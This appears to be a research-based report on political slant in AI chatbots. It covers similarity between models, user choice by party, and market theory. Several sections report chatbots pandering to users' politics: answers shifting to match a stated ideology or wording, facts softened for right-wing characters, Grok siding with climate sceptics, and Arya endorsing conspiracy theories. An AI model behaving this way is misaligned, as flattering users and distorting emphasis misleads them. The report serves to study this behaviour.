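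When the researchers asked for a text against a proposal, all six models wrote one at least 97% of the time, and when they asked for a text in favour, the models wrote one in 83% to 93% of cases. A person who wants the other side's case can therefore get it from any of these models, so the differences between them matter most to people who do not think to ask.

### Do the chatbots use the same ideas?

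Röttger and colleagues found even greater similarity in November 2024, before Grok's changes, when they tested eight models from four developers. They compared how often each model wrote for, against or neutrally on each issue. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap, the least similar pair averaged 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutrally about Chinese internet restrictions, where the others were critical, and it usually wrote favourably about the country's political system. The test did not include Grok, so comparing these results with the Swedish ones cannot show whether the market as a whole has become more varied.

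Two essays can take the same side for different reasons. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models also share ideas by giving 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Responses from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river. Two of Alibaba's models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

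These percentages are less alarming than they sound. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison: pairs of responses that answered the same request but expressed different ideas. Typical pairs still had a similarity of 70% to 72% because they were about the same thing. The lower end of the original range is therefore about what we would expect from models with different ideas.

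Some of the effect remains despite this criticism. The original study's pairs exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 604 of the 750 responses included a river. But time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried, and neither team asked people to write metaphors, so human writers might choose rivers nearly as often.

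Most requests in these studies were not political, so the studies are only indirect evidence about political answers. If chatbots' political answers are similar too, someone who asks three chatbots about rent control may get the same two or three arguments from each. That would make fragmentation less likely, but it would also mean that having more chatbots does little to broaden the range of viewpoints people hear.

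### Facts, values and emphasis

Two answers about the death penalty can differ on a fact, such as whether executions deter murder. Even when they don't contradict each other on any fact, they can weigh mercy against retribution differently or include different facts. The American and Swedish tests mostly measure these differences in values and in the choice of facts. Hall told Schaul that most political questions, unlike a question about the speed of light, have no known right answer because you have to "add your values on top" of the facts.

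There is little evidence that the mainstream chatbots disagree much about checkable facts. In research that Dan Williams cites, even Grok, with web search, roughly agreed with professional fact-checkers. A left-leaning score may sometimes partly reflect accuracy. The Decoder points out that on some of the Post's topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a chatbot that reports the consensus looks left-leaning. Röttger and colleagues mention research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left, but cannot say whether such training caused the lean they found.

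Differences in emphasis can also fragment public opinion, but they are easier to resolve than disagreements about what happened. A neighbour can easily tell someone an argument they haven't heard, but a person who believes in a secret plot has a reason to distrust the neighbour too.

### Arya and the importance of outliers

The tests of Arya seem to contradict each other. Brookings' quizzes placed it on the far right in late 2025, yet in the Post's test of June 2026 it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the tests, and choosing an option in a quiz is a different task from writing a short answer. The system prompt may explain most of the difference. Brookings used Gab's paid chatbot in ordinary chat windows, presumably with Gab's own instructions in place. The Post accessed the model through code and supplied a system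 prompt that asked only for short, plain answers. If Gab's conservative instructions were missing, the Post may have tested a much less conservative version than Gab's customers use, just as the business version of Grok was more neutral than the public one.

A weakness of this explanation is that Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to further training, and the effects of training should persist when the prompt changes. Asking Arya the Post's questions in Gab's own app would show how much the prompt matters.

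The subject of the conversation may matter too. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) describe how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots' responses to hateful and conspiratorial ideas. Analysts held 180 conversations of ten prompts each, about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In some they played a curious person with no extremist views, and in others a convinced extremist or someone who wanted to act. They scored each of the 1,800 answers for risk from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the answer clearly reinforced harmful beliefs.

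Arya scored 4 or more on 162 of its 180 answers. The other nine chatbots scored that high on 54 of their 1,620 answers, or one in 30, and more than half of those came from three "companion" chatbots designed to act as friends. ChatGPT and Claude had none, and Grok had two. Arya often added conspiratorial or extremist claims that the user had not asked for. It encouraged or escalated the ideas in 97% of its answers to the merely curious person, so agreement with an extremist user cannot explain its behaviour.

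The high-risk answers differ in more than emphasis, since their most common harm was endorsing conspiracy theories, which are claims about what is true. The ISD and the Post could both be right about Arya if it answers ordinary questions about taxes much like other chatbots but answers questions about Jews very differently.

An average over the whole market would hide this kind of outlier. The six mainstream general-purpose chatbots that ISD tested gave high-risk answers about 2% of the time, compared with 90% for Arya. If 1% of conversations on these subjects took place with Arya and the rest were spread evenly over the other six, Arya would produce nearly a third of all the high-risk answers. The 1% is hypothetical, and people drawn to such ideas may well choose Arya more often than that. Gab's AI app has been available in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026.

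## Does the same chatbot tell different people different things?

Public opinion can fragment even if everyone uses the same chatbot, because the chatbot may adapt its answers to each person's politics. Researchers have found such adaptation in almost every model they have tested, but its size varies greatly. Just before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT's answers in real people's accounts shifted only slightly towards each person's side. In experiments with simulated users who state a political identity or argue for a position, models' answers often shift much further.

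If a chatbot adapts its answers to each user's politics, people on the left and right can use the same product, and the company has less reason to build one for each side. Users may not realise that other people are getting different answers.

### How a chatbot learns a user's politics

Some users tell the chatbot how they vote, as Adam Johnson did before he went through his West Virginia ballot with ChatGPT. Others reveal their politics through their opinions. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had simulated users make a few remarks about abortion, climate change or Catalan independence, without naming a party, and then asked six models to guess where each user stood politically. All six models' guesses closely followed the views the users had expressed.

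A chatbot with a memory can also draw on earlier conversations. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that researchers examined 2,050 memories ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. Users had asked for only 4% of them, and ChatGPT had created the rest on its own. The memories covered people's goals and beliefs as well as facts about them. Turning memory off does not make a user anonymous, because the model often still has access to the person's name and general location.

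Some adaptation is harmless or useful. A soybean farmer who asks about tariffs probably wants to hear about exports, and a car buyer about prices. The problem is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user seems to want to hear. Timoneda explains that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so feedback training makes the model more agreeable as well as more helpful.

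Users seem to like chatbots that agree with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbots that show several perspectives, cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did. Users also trusted these chatbots more than less agreeable ones. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep some sycophancy.

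Companies may also openly let users choose a chatbot's political leaning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that ChatGPT should start from the middle but that users should be able to push it a long way: "If you're like, 'I want you to be conservative,' it should reflect you." A person who asks for a conservative chatbot knows they are getting one, but someone whose chatbot has inferred their politics from old conversations may not know it has adapted to them.

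### When the user names a party

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether a model's answers change when only the asker's stated identity changes. They collected 30,990 responses from six models to two political quizzes and a large set of Pew survey questions. Pew had already asked the public the survey questions, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

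They then took the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most and began each with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In a smaller test of 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| What the asker said | Questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
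| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about themselves | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models switched from the Democratic to the Republican side of the survey questions when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive changed their answers much less, probably because the models already leaned left.

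Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason. When they asked the models to describe the person asking an ordinary test question, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models may have associated such people with left-leaning answers and adjusted their own answers to match. In that case, audits that find a left lean are partly measuring sycophancy towards the auditor. The models' answers hardly changed when the asker claimed to be a university researcher, which fits this explanation.

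The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. A model that leans left for other reasons might also predict that the asker wants a left-leaning answer, because it rates that answer as the best one. The added sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", describes the asker, but a model could easily read it as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. The model would then be following an instruction rather than flattering the asker, and the results would exaggerate how much models adapt to someone who mentions their politics in passing.

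Still, the results change how we should interpret the American tests of slant. The readers who judged most models left-leaning were rating answers that weren't written for any particular user. A Republican whose chatbot has information about their politics may get less left-leaning answers, so chatbots may be less uniformly left-leaning in daily use than in tests. Democrats and Republicans would then also get less similar answers than the tests imply.

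Brazilian researchers also found that all 21 models they tested moved towards the side the user declared (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*). Answers to left-wing and right-wing users differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. The models did not say anything false, but they left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's views. These omissions can leave neighbours who use the same chatbot with different facts, just as using two chatbots with different slants would.

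### When only the wording changes

People on opposite sides of an issue often use different words for it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference in wording alone changes a model's answer, an effect they call ideological mimicry. They wrote two versions of each question using each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics in American, British and Australian politics.

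The change of vocabulary reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. The best-known chatbots run on closed models, so the lower figure is probably closer to what most people experience. Even at that rate, about one pair in 24 is reversed by a change that most users would make without thinking.

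The researchers also gave the models short biographies of the user that varied in race, gender, age, education and political ideology. A stated ideology changed the answers far more than any other characteristic. The models did not, for instance, answer an older white man as if he had said he was conservative.

Building a political assumption into a question, such as that immigration strains public services, had a larger effect than changing its vocabulary. But part of this effect may come from the models' general tendency to agree. In the multiple-choice version, a model that agreed with every statement would seem to switch sides whenever the statement did. The Swedish test of writing requests had a similar problem.

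### ChatGPT in 160 real accounts

Simulated users cannot show what a chatbot has learned about a real person over months of use. The Algorithms+Elections Project therefore recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent the same kinds of questions through each person's own account. Some were about candidates' positions or the effects of tariffs, and others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most.

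The extension sent each question to ChatGPT twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of memory from chance. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no information about which answers had used memory.

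With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own side by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory would therefore add less than 0.2 points to the difference between the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican.

The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Personalised answers were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, as the Algorithms+Elections Project also reports, but their sources and tone did not differ substantially. The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasised.

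A small average can include some large changes. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate (−3) with memory on. Turning memory on made the answer more balanced for an Ohio Republican who asked about drug prices, moving it from favouring the Democrats (−1.5) to neutral. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and either change could be partly due to chance.

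The audit probably understates how much answers differ in practice. Political scientists wrote the questions, so Democrats and Republicans used identical wording, and the audit could not detect the mimicry that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found. It also stopped after one answer, before anyone could argue. The results are preliminary and depend on two AI judges that might overlook the same kinds of slant. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a separate project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has also found that answers vary by user, but its researchers consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

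### Long arguments with simulated users

*AI Pandering* (2026), a study from earlier in the year, found that chatbots accommodated users much more. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, in three tones of voice. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots converged on the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

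This is compatible with the Princeton result, because a chatbot could concede something in nine conversations out of ten and still move only a little in each. The 60% to 90% figure is a share of conversations, while the 0.10 is an average distance.

The simulated users also showed their politics much more clearly than most people do. They had instructions to persuade the chatbot and argued for a consistent set of political beliefs over several rounds. ChatGPT's memories of the 160 real users probably included plenty of material unrelated to politics, such as recipes and work emails. Timoneda cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

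The scoring made agreement easy to find, because the simulated user decided whether it had won and ended the conversation with a codeword for success or failure. Some of its positions were also easy to accept. The right-wing populist believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and a chatbot can agree with that without disputing any facts about vaccines. The liberal character argued that American elections are secure, which the evidence supports. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as "a ceiling rather than a floor" for what happens in ordinary use.

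The answers to their follow-up questions are more convincing evidence, because every character asked these questions in the same words after the argument ended. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time, but to the right-wing populist only 60% to 70% of the time. Many of the other answers mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. These answers were softer but not false. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whichever character asked. Its explanation of global warming did not vary with the user's politics either.

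The chatbots also recommended different reading to different characters. Grok gave 52% of its recommendations of right-wing news outlets to the right-wing populist and 2% to the progressive activist. ChatGPT gave two thirds of its recommendations of George Orwell's books to the populist. Such recommendations could matter more than a softened answer, since they affect what people read after the conversation. In the Princeton audit, however, memory did not substantially change the sources ChatGPT cited.

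Bisbee and colleagues also looked for the effect in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "estate tax") to +1 (conservative terms such as "death tax"). For each point that the user's score rose, ChatGPT's rose by 0.32. ChatGPT therefore accommodates real users to some extent too, but repeating someone's vocabulary is weak evidence of agreeing with them.

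### Who gets an answer, and on which subjects

Some chatbots avoid telling users different things by declining to take a position, but they can still treat users unequally if they decline for some and answer others. Timoneda tested for this in 7,500 conversations, in an experiment published in September 2026. Simulated users revealed their views, asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for an answer. Timoneda counted a response as a refusal whenever the model gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides.

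OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its average ranged from 8.4 for liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok usually refused, but when it did take a position, it averaged about 4 with strong liberals and almost 0 with strong conservatives.

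If researchers score refusals as neutral, every model except GPT-5.5 looks balanced on abortion, although their users had quite different experiences. Gemma's approach is the least likely to fragment the public, because conservatives and liberals hear the same arguments. DeepSeek's model refused to answer the users' question, but by then it had already replied to four remarks about abortion, and its replies to the two groups had moved steadily apart.

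How much the chatbots adapted their answers to the user depended as much on the subject as on the model. All six adapted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to the user's taste, so those that didn't do the same on abortion were capable of it. All six condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser who kept pressing. On climate change, four gave practically the same answer to sceptics and to people who accepted the science. Gemma avoided the question in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it took their side outright.

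A company can also change whom its model accommodates. In February 2026, an older model, Grok 3, gave liberal answers on abortion to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives, when it answered. By July, Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives but not liberals. With refusals scored as neutral, the overall average moved only from 5.1 to 4.7, so an ordinary test of slant could easily have missed the change.

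Timoneda ran the models through code or on local computers, without the memory and other features of the commercial products. One of the models, Gemma, is not the one behind Google's Gemini chatbot. The experiment therefore shows how differently models can treat users, but not how often the public encounters such differences.

### Can users correct for flattery?

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical economics paper, explains why users who know that a chatbot flatters people can only partly correct for it. The paper models an AI that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to tell the user something welcome. Users who underestimate the second aim mistake flattery for information, so their political preferences distort their beliefs about facts. Users who understand it can subtract the predictable slant, but they still learn less, because the AI's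 answers depend less on the truth.

Suppose a supporter of tariffs asks a chatbot how much tariffs have raised prices. If the chatbot would say "a little" whether the true increase was 1% or 3%, the supporter cannot work out the true figure from the answer. An opponent who would hear "a lot" in either case has the same problem. Even if both realise that the chatbot is telling them what they want to hear, they may still be unable to tell which of them is closer to the truth.

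Comparing answers with someone who holds the opposite view would help, and so would asking the chatbot for the opposing case. Zanoni Dias, one of the Brazilian researchers, recommends asking the chatbot for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against. The models in the Swedish test nearly always wrote the opposing case on request, but people whose chatbot already agrees with them have little reason to ask for it.

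## Do people choose chatbots that share their politics?

Some do. When researchers let Americans pick from several chatbots, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. On X, the people who ask Grok to check facts lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. But Grok and Claude have relatively few users, and most chatbot users in both parties use ChatGPT, so sorting by party affects only a small part of the public so far.

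### An experiment with four chatbots

In *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026), Michael Heseltine and colleagues had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and later choose one of the systems in a task that paid for accuracy. They randomly assigned participants to see either brand names or neutral labels, and to start with either political or general-knowledge questions. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later, paid one, according to a summary in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026).

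To see how large these gaps are, suppose there are only two chatbots, one to suit each party, and the same share of each party, p, picks its own. A share of 1 − p then picks the other party's chatbot, so the gap between the parties is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A gap of 10.3 points means that 55% of people pick the chatbot that suits their party, and a gap of 19.9 points means that 60% do, compared with 50% if people chose at random. Even in the paid task, about two people in five would pick the other party's chatbot.

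The gap grew in the paid task, even though people who choose a worse chatbot out of party loyalty earn less. Participants may have believed that the chatbot they associated with their side was more accurate. But the paid task also came later, after they had seen more answers, so experience could explain the growth as well as payment could. Paying only some of the participants in the same round would separate the effects of payment and experience.

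Participants were also loyal, with 71% returning to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four. Törnberg and colleagues' separate estimates for the two groups work out at about 77% for people who saw the brand names and 65% for people who saw only labels. Brand names therefore strengthened loyalty, but most of the loyalty did not depend on them. People may have liked the answers or stayed with what they knew.

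Törnberg and colleagues do not report the partisan gap separately for named and unnamed systems, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the systems' reputations. They think the models themselves probably differed only modestly. A Republican who chose Grok for its politics in 2025, when most readers judged its answers left-leaning, may have got much the same answers as a Democrat using another chatbot. This kind of sorting separates audiences without giving them very different information.

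People are more likely to choose a chatbot that shares their politics when the political difference is obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the like-minded bot when given a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want sycophantic AI that would keep them in an echo chamber. But they were judging anonymous answers, whereas customers choose between products with famous owners. People who all want a neutral chatbot can still choose different ones along party lines if they disagree about which one is neutral. Some Republicans may pick Grok because they think it is the fair one, which is how Musk markets it.

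### Grok and Perplexity on X

On X, users can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether it is true, and the chatbot replies in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics or current events. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Some requests were jokes, but Indicator, a news site, reports that "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it.

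On X, people who asked Grok questions were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. X's user base may lean Republican, which could explain Grok's audience but not Perplexity's. Perplexity is an odd choice for anyone looking for a left-wing chatbot, since its engine also powers Truth Search on Donald Trump's social network. Many of its Democratic users may have been avoiding Elon Musk's Grok.

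These figures describe each bot's audience, but they don't show which bot most Democrats used. Suppose Grok received 900 requests, 600 from Republicans and 300 from Democrats, while Perplexity received 100, 30 from Republicans and 70 from Democrats. Perplexity's audience would be mostly Democratic, yet Democrats would have sent 300 of their 370 requests to Grok. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because Grok is built into X and Perplexity is not.

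Republicans who used Grok still got unwelcome verdicts. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research had found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people.

Neither party's favourite bot was clearly the better fact-checker. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through the API did better than the public bot, matching the humans at a rate not significantly below 64.0%. Dan Williams's point that Grok roughly agrees with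 professional fact-checkers therefore fits those versions better than the bot people used on X.

When Grok and Perplexity had both rated the same post, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false, so people who consult only one of the bots could come away with opposite beliefs. In the remaining third the verdicts differed less sharply. This is more factual disagreement than the tests of slant would suggest, although users probably ask about posts that are hard to judge. It would divide Republicans from Democrats only if each bot's mistakes tended to favour its own audience, because random mistakes would leave individuals with different beliefs regardless of party.

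Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses split by party when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A chatbot's reputation can affect whether people accept an answer as well as whether they ask for one. This supports Rozado's worry about distrust, because even if everyone on X asked the same bot, one side might dismiss its answers.

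Grok may also be replacing a fact-checking system that the two sides share. In X's Community Notes, volunteers write corrections, and a note normally appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the trend of the previous three months. Something else that happened at the same time may explain the drop, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar drop in proposed notes, do not claim that Grok caused it.

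### What most people use

X is an unusual place to study how people choose chatbots, because its users argue about politics in public and its owner makes one of the chatbots. The wider market looks different in the table, which combines results from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) and YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026). YouGov asked people who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they liked or preferred using most.

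| Chatbot | US adults who use it (Pew Research Center) | Recent AI users who prefer it (YouGov) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 33.7% |
| Gemini | 24% | 18.2% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 17% | 8.2% |
| Meta AI | 14% | not in the top five |
| Grok | 8% | not in the top five |
| Claude | 6% | 6.1% |

These shares limit how much users can sort by party between Grok and Claude. Gottfried and colleagues report that 45% of adults in the Pew survey were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 49% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. If every Grok user were a Republican, Grok would reach only 18% of Republicans (8 ÷ 45). If every Claude user were a Democrat, Claude would reach 12% of Democrats (6 ÷ 49). Under the less extreme assumption that 60% of Grok's users are Republicans and 40% are Democrats, 11% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats would use it, a gap of four points. Many Grok users probably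 also use ChatGPT, since the average chatbot user has more than one product.

Few surveys break down the use of each chatbot by party. One by the market research company EMI Research Solutions found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the products ranked in the same order among Republicans, Democrats and independents. EMI's overall figures are higher than Pew's, so its sample may have contained a larger share of keen internet users. Still, there is no sign that Republicans avoid ChatGPT, even though OpenAI's model gave the most one-sidedly left-leaning answers in The Washington Post's test.

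Chatbot use varies much more by age and income than by party. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, compared with 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 or over. Claude's share falls from 10% in the youngest group to 1% in the oldest, and in EMI's survey it rises with income, from 7% to 13%. Claude's users could therefore lean towards one party even if nobody chose it for its politics.

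### Why people pick a chatbot

Most people use chatbots for reasons that have little to do with politics. Gottfried and colleagues report that about four in ten adults use one to search for information and 38% of employed adults use one for tasks at work, while far fewer get news from one. An employer may choose the chatbot its staff use, and Google, Microsoft and Meta build theirs into services that people already use. Törnberg and colleagues themselves accept that quality, price and convenience may matter far more than political identity.

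The biggest recent shift in preferences was between two general products. Between February and July 2026, Gemini gained 6.8 points and ChatGPT lost 5.9, while Claude gained only 0.8 (YouGov, 2026). Readers and the Post both found Google's models less slanted than OpenAI's, which may be why some people switched, but Gemini's place in Google's search engine and phones is a more obvious explanation.

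Partisan differences in AI use at work can also arise without anyone making a political choice. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. When they compared people with the same level of education, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI than Democrats. Democrats more often have jobs well suited to AI and employers who encourage its use. The study measured how much people use AI, not which products they use, so it cannot rule out that people choose brands that match their politics.

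Attitudes to AI companies have become more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed them similarly in the 2024 Axios Harris reputation poll, but that Democrats' views had become much less favourable by 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had not differed meaningfully. This distrust might eventually lead Democrats to give up chatbots altogether, which would divide users from non-users, but it had not done so by February 2026.

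### How many people sort for political information

Only some users ask chatbots about politics, which makes the group smaller still. In Van Green's survey, 8% of adults, or about one chatbot user in six, used chatbots for election information. At most 14% of adults use Grok or Claude. If they ask about elections as often as other chatbot users, roughly 2% of adults get election information from either one. Replacing the 8% with the 40% estimate that the Algorithms+Elections Project cites would raise that share to about 11%. Both the 2% and the 11% include Democrats who use Grok and Republicans who use Claude, so the share who have sorted by party must be lower.

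The calculation leaves out people who use openly partisan chatbots, because Pew did not ask about Arya or Truth Search. Arya's users are the most likely to see claims that no mainstream chatbot would make. The calculation may also understate Grok's reach, because Grok's replies on X are public. Democrats who never ask Grok anything can still read its replies to Republicans.

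## Would competition and user feedback drive chatbots further apart?

Competition and user feedback could drive chatbots apart, but nobody has yet shown this happening in the real market. In economic theories of news, newspapers competing for divided readers may slant their reports beyond those readers' own beliefs. Chatbot companies can also train a language model on its users' ratings, which ties the product closely to its audience. In an experiment from September 2026, copies of the same model gave different answers to 12% to 41% of divisive questions after training on ratings from simulated audiences with opposite politics. Such differences may grow or fade, depending on how much politics influences people's choice of chatbot and how firmly companies keep their models neutral.

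### Why rival newspapers slant

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) explains slant without assuming that owners or journalists are biased. It assumes only that readers enjoy news that confirms their beliefs and that newspapers can choose which details to print. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two newspapers could slant the story in opposite directions without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes a gloomy economist. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points but omits the level, and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

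In the theory, readers dislike news that is far from what they believe, but they also dislike blatant slanting. The report a reader likes most is therefore a compromise between the reader's belief and the data, and it is closer to the belief if the reader cares more about confirmation. If all readers share a belief, competition between newspapers lowers the price but doesn't reduce the slant, because every paper prints the same compromise.

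Competition makes slant worse when readers disagree. If readers' views are spread evenly along a scale from −1 to +1, a single newspaper that wants to sell to all of them slants towards 0, the middle. Two rivals slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, which are more extreme than any reader. They stay far apart so that both can charge more. A paper that moved towards the middle would win some of its rival's readers, but the two would become closer substitutes and have to cut their prices. If readers care equally about accuracy and having their views confirmed, then when the data are neutral, the single newspaper reports 0 and the rivals report −0.75 and +0.75.

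Someone who reads both papers can still end up well informed, because each leaves out only facts that favour the other side, and together they print them all. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this person the "conscientious reader". Their example is Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. The left-wing press collected details that excused him and the right-wing press collected details that condemned him, so anyone who read both got a fairly complete picture. Reading two papers that slant the same way is much less useful, because the less slanted one already contains every fact in the other.

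The theory therefore predicts that opinion will fragment among people who rely on one source and broaden among people who use several. It also assumes that newspapers omit facts but never invent them. Comparing Arya's conspiracy theories with another chatbot's answers would not give anyone all the facts, because some of Arya's claims are false.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI. It describes a user of several AI systems, none of which quite shares the user's goals. If the user's preferences are close to some blend of the systems' preferences, competition among the systems can serve the user about as well as a single system that shared those preferences exactly. A moderate could do well with one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot, but a pacifist whose chatbots all favour a strong army would not, because no blend of their views comes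 close to pacifism. Greater variety among the systems makes a close blend more likely. The paper's tests used film recommendations, ethical judgements and simulated competition, so they only indirectly support using several chatbots for political advice.

### How the chatbot market differs

The prediction that rivals become more extreme than their customers depends on price competition, and many people use chatbots for free. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) surveys the theories and finds that competition has ambiguous effects on slant. Without price competition, some theories predict that both rivals will move to the middle, while others predict that each will serve one side without becoming more extreme than its readers want. Advertising can also pull rivals closer together.

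A company that offers several political versions of its own chatbot has even less reason to make them extreme. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that the owner of two newspapers would suit each to its readers' tastes but would gain nothing by slanting them further, since the papers would not be trying to undercut each other on price. The same should apply to the version of ChatGPT that Sam Altman has proposed, which would become conservative on request.

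People may also want a like-minded source because its advice is more useful to them, not just because they enjoy being told they are right. Gentzkow and colleagues describe readers who, in effect, delegate a decision to a newspaper. A voter who usually prefers conservative candidates, and would abandon one only over a serious scandal, wants an adviser with the same standard. An adviser that recommended the other candidate over a minor lapse would be less useful to that voter, even if its facts were accurate. This motive may matter more for chatbots than for newspapers, because people can ask a chatbot directly what to do. It rewards companies for selecting and weighing facts as the user would, but not for getting facts wrong.

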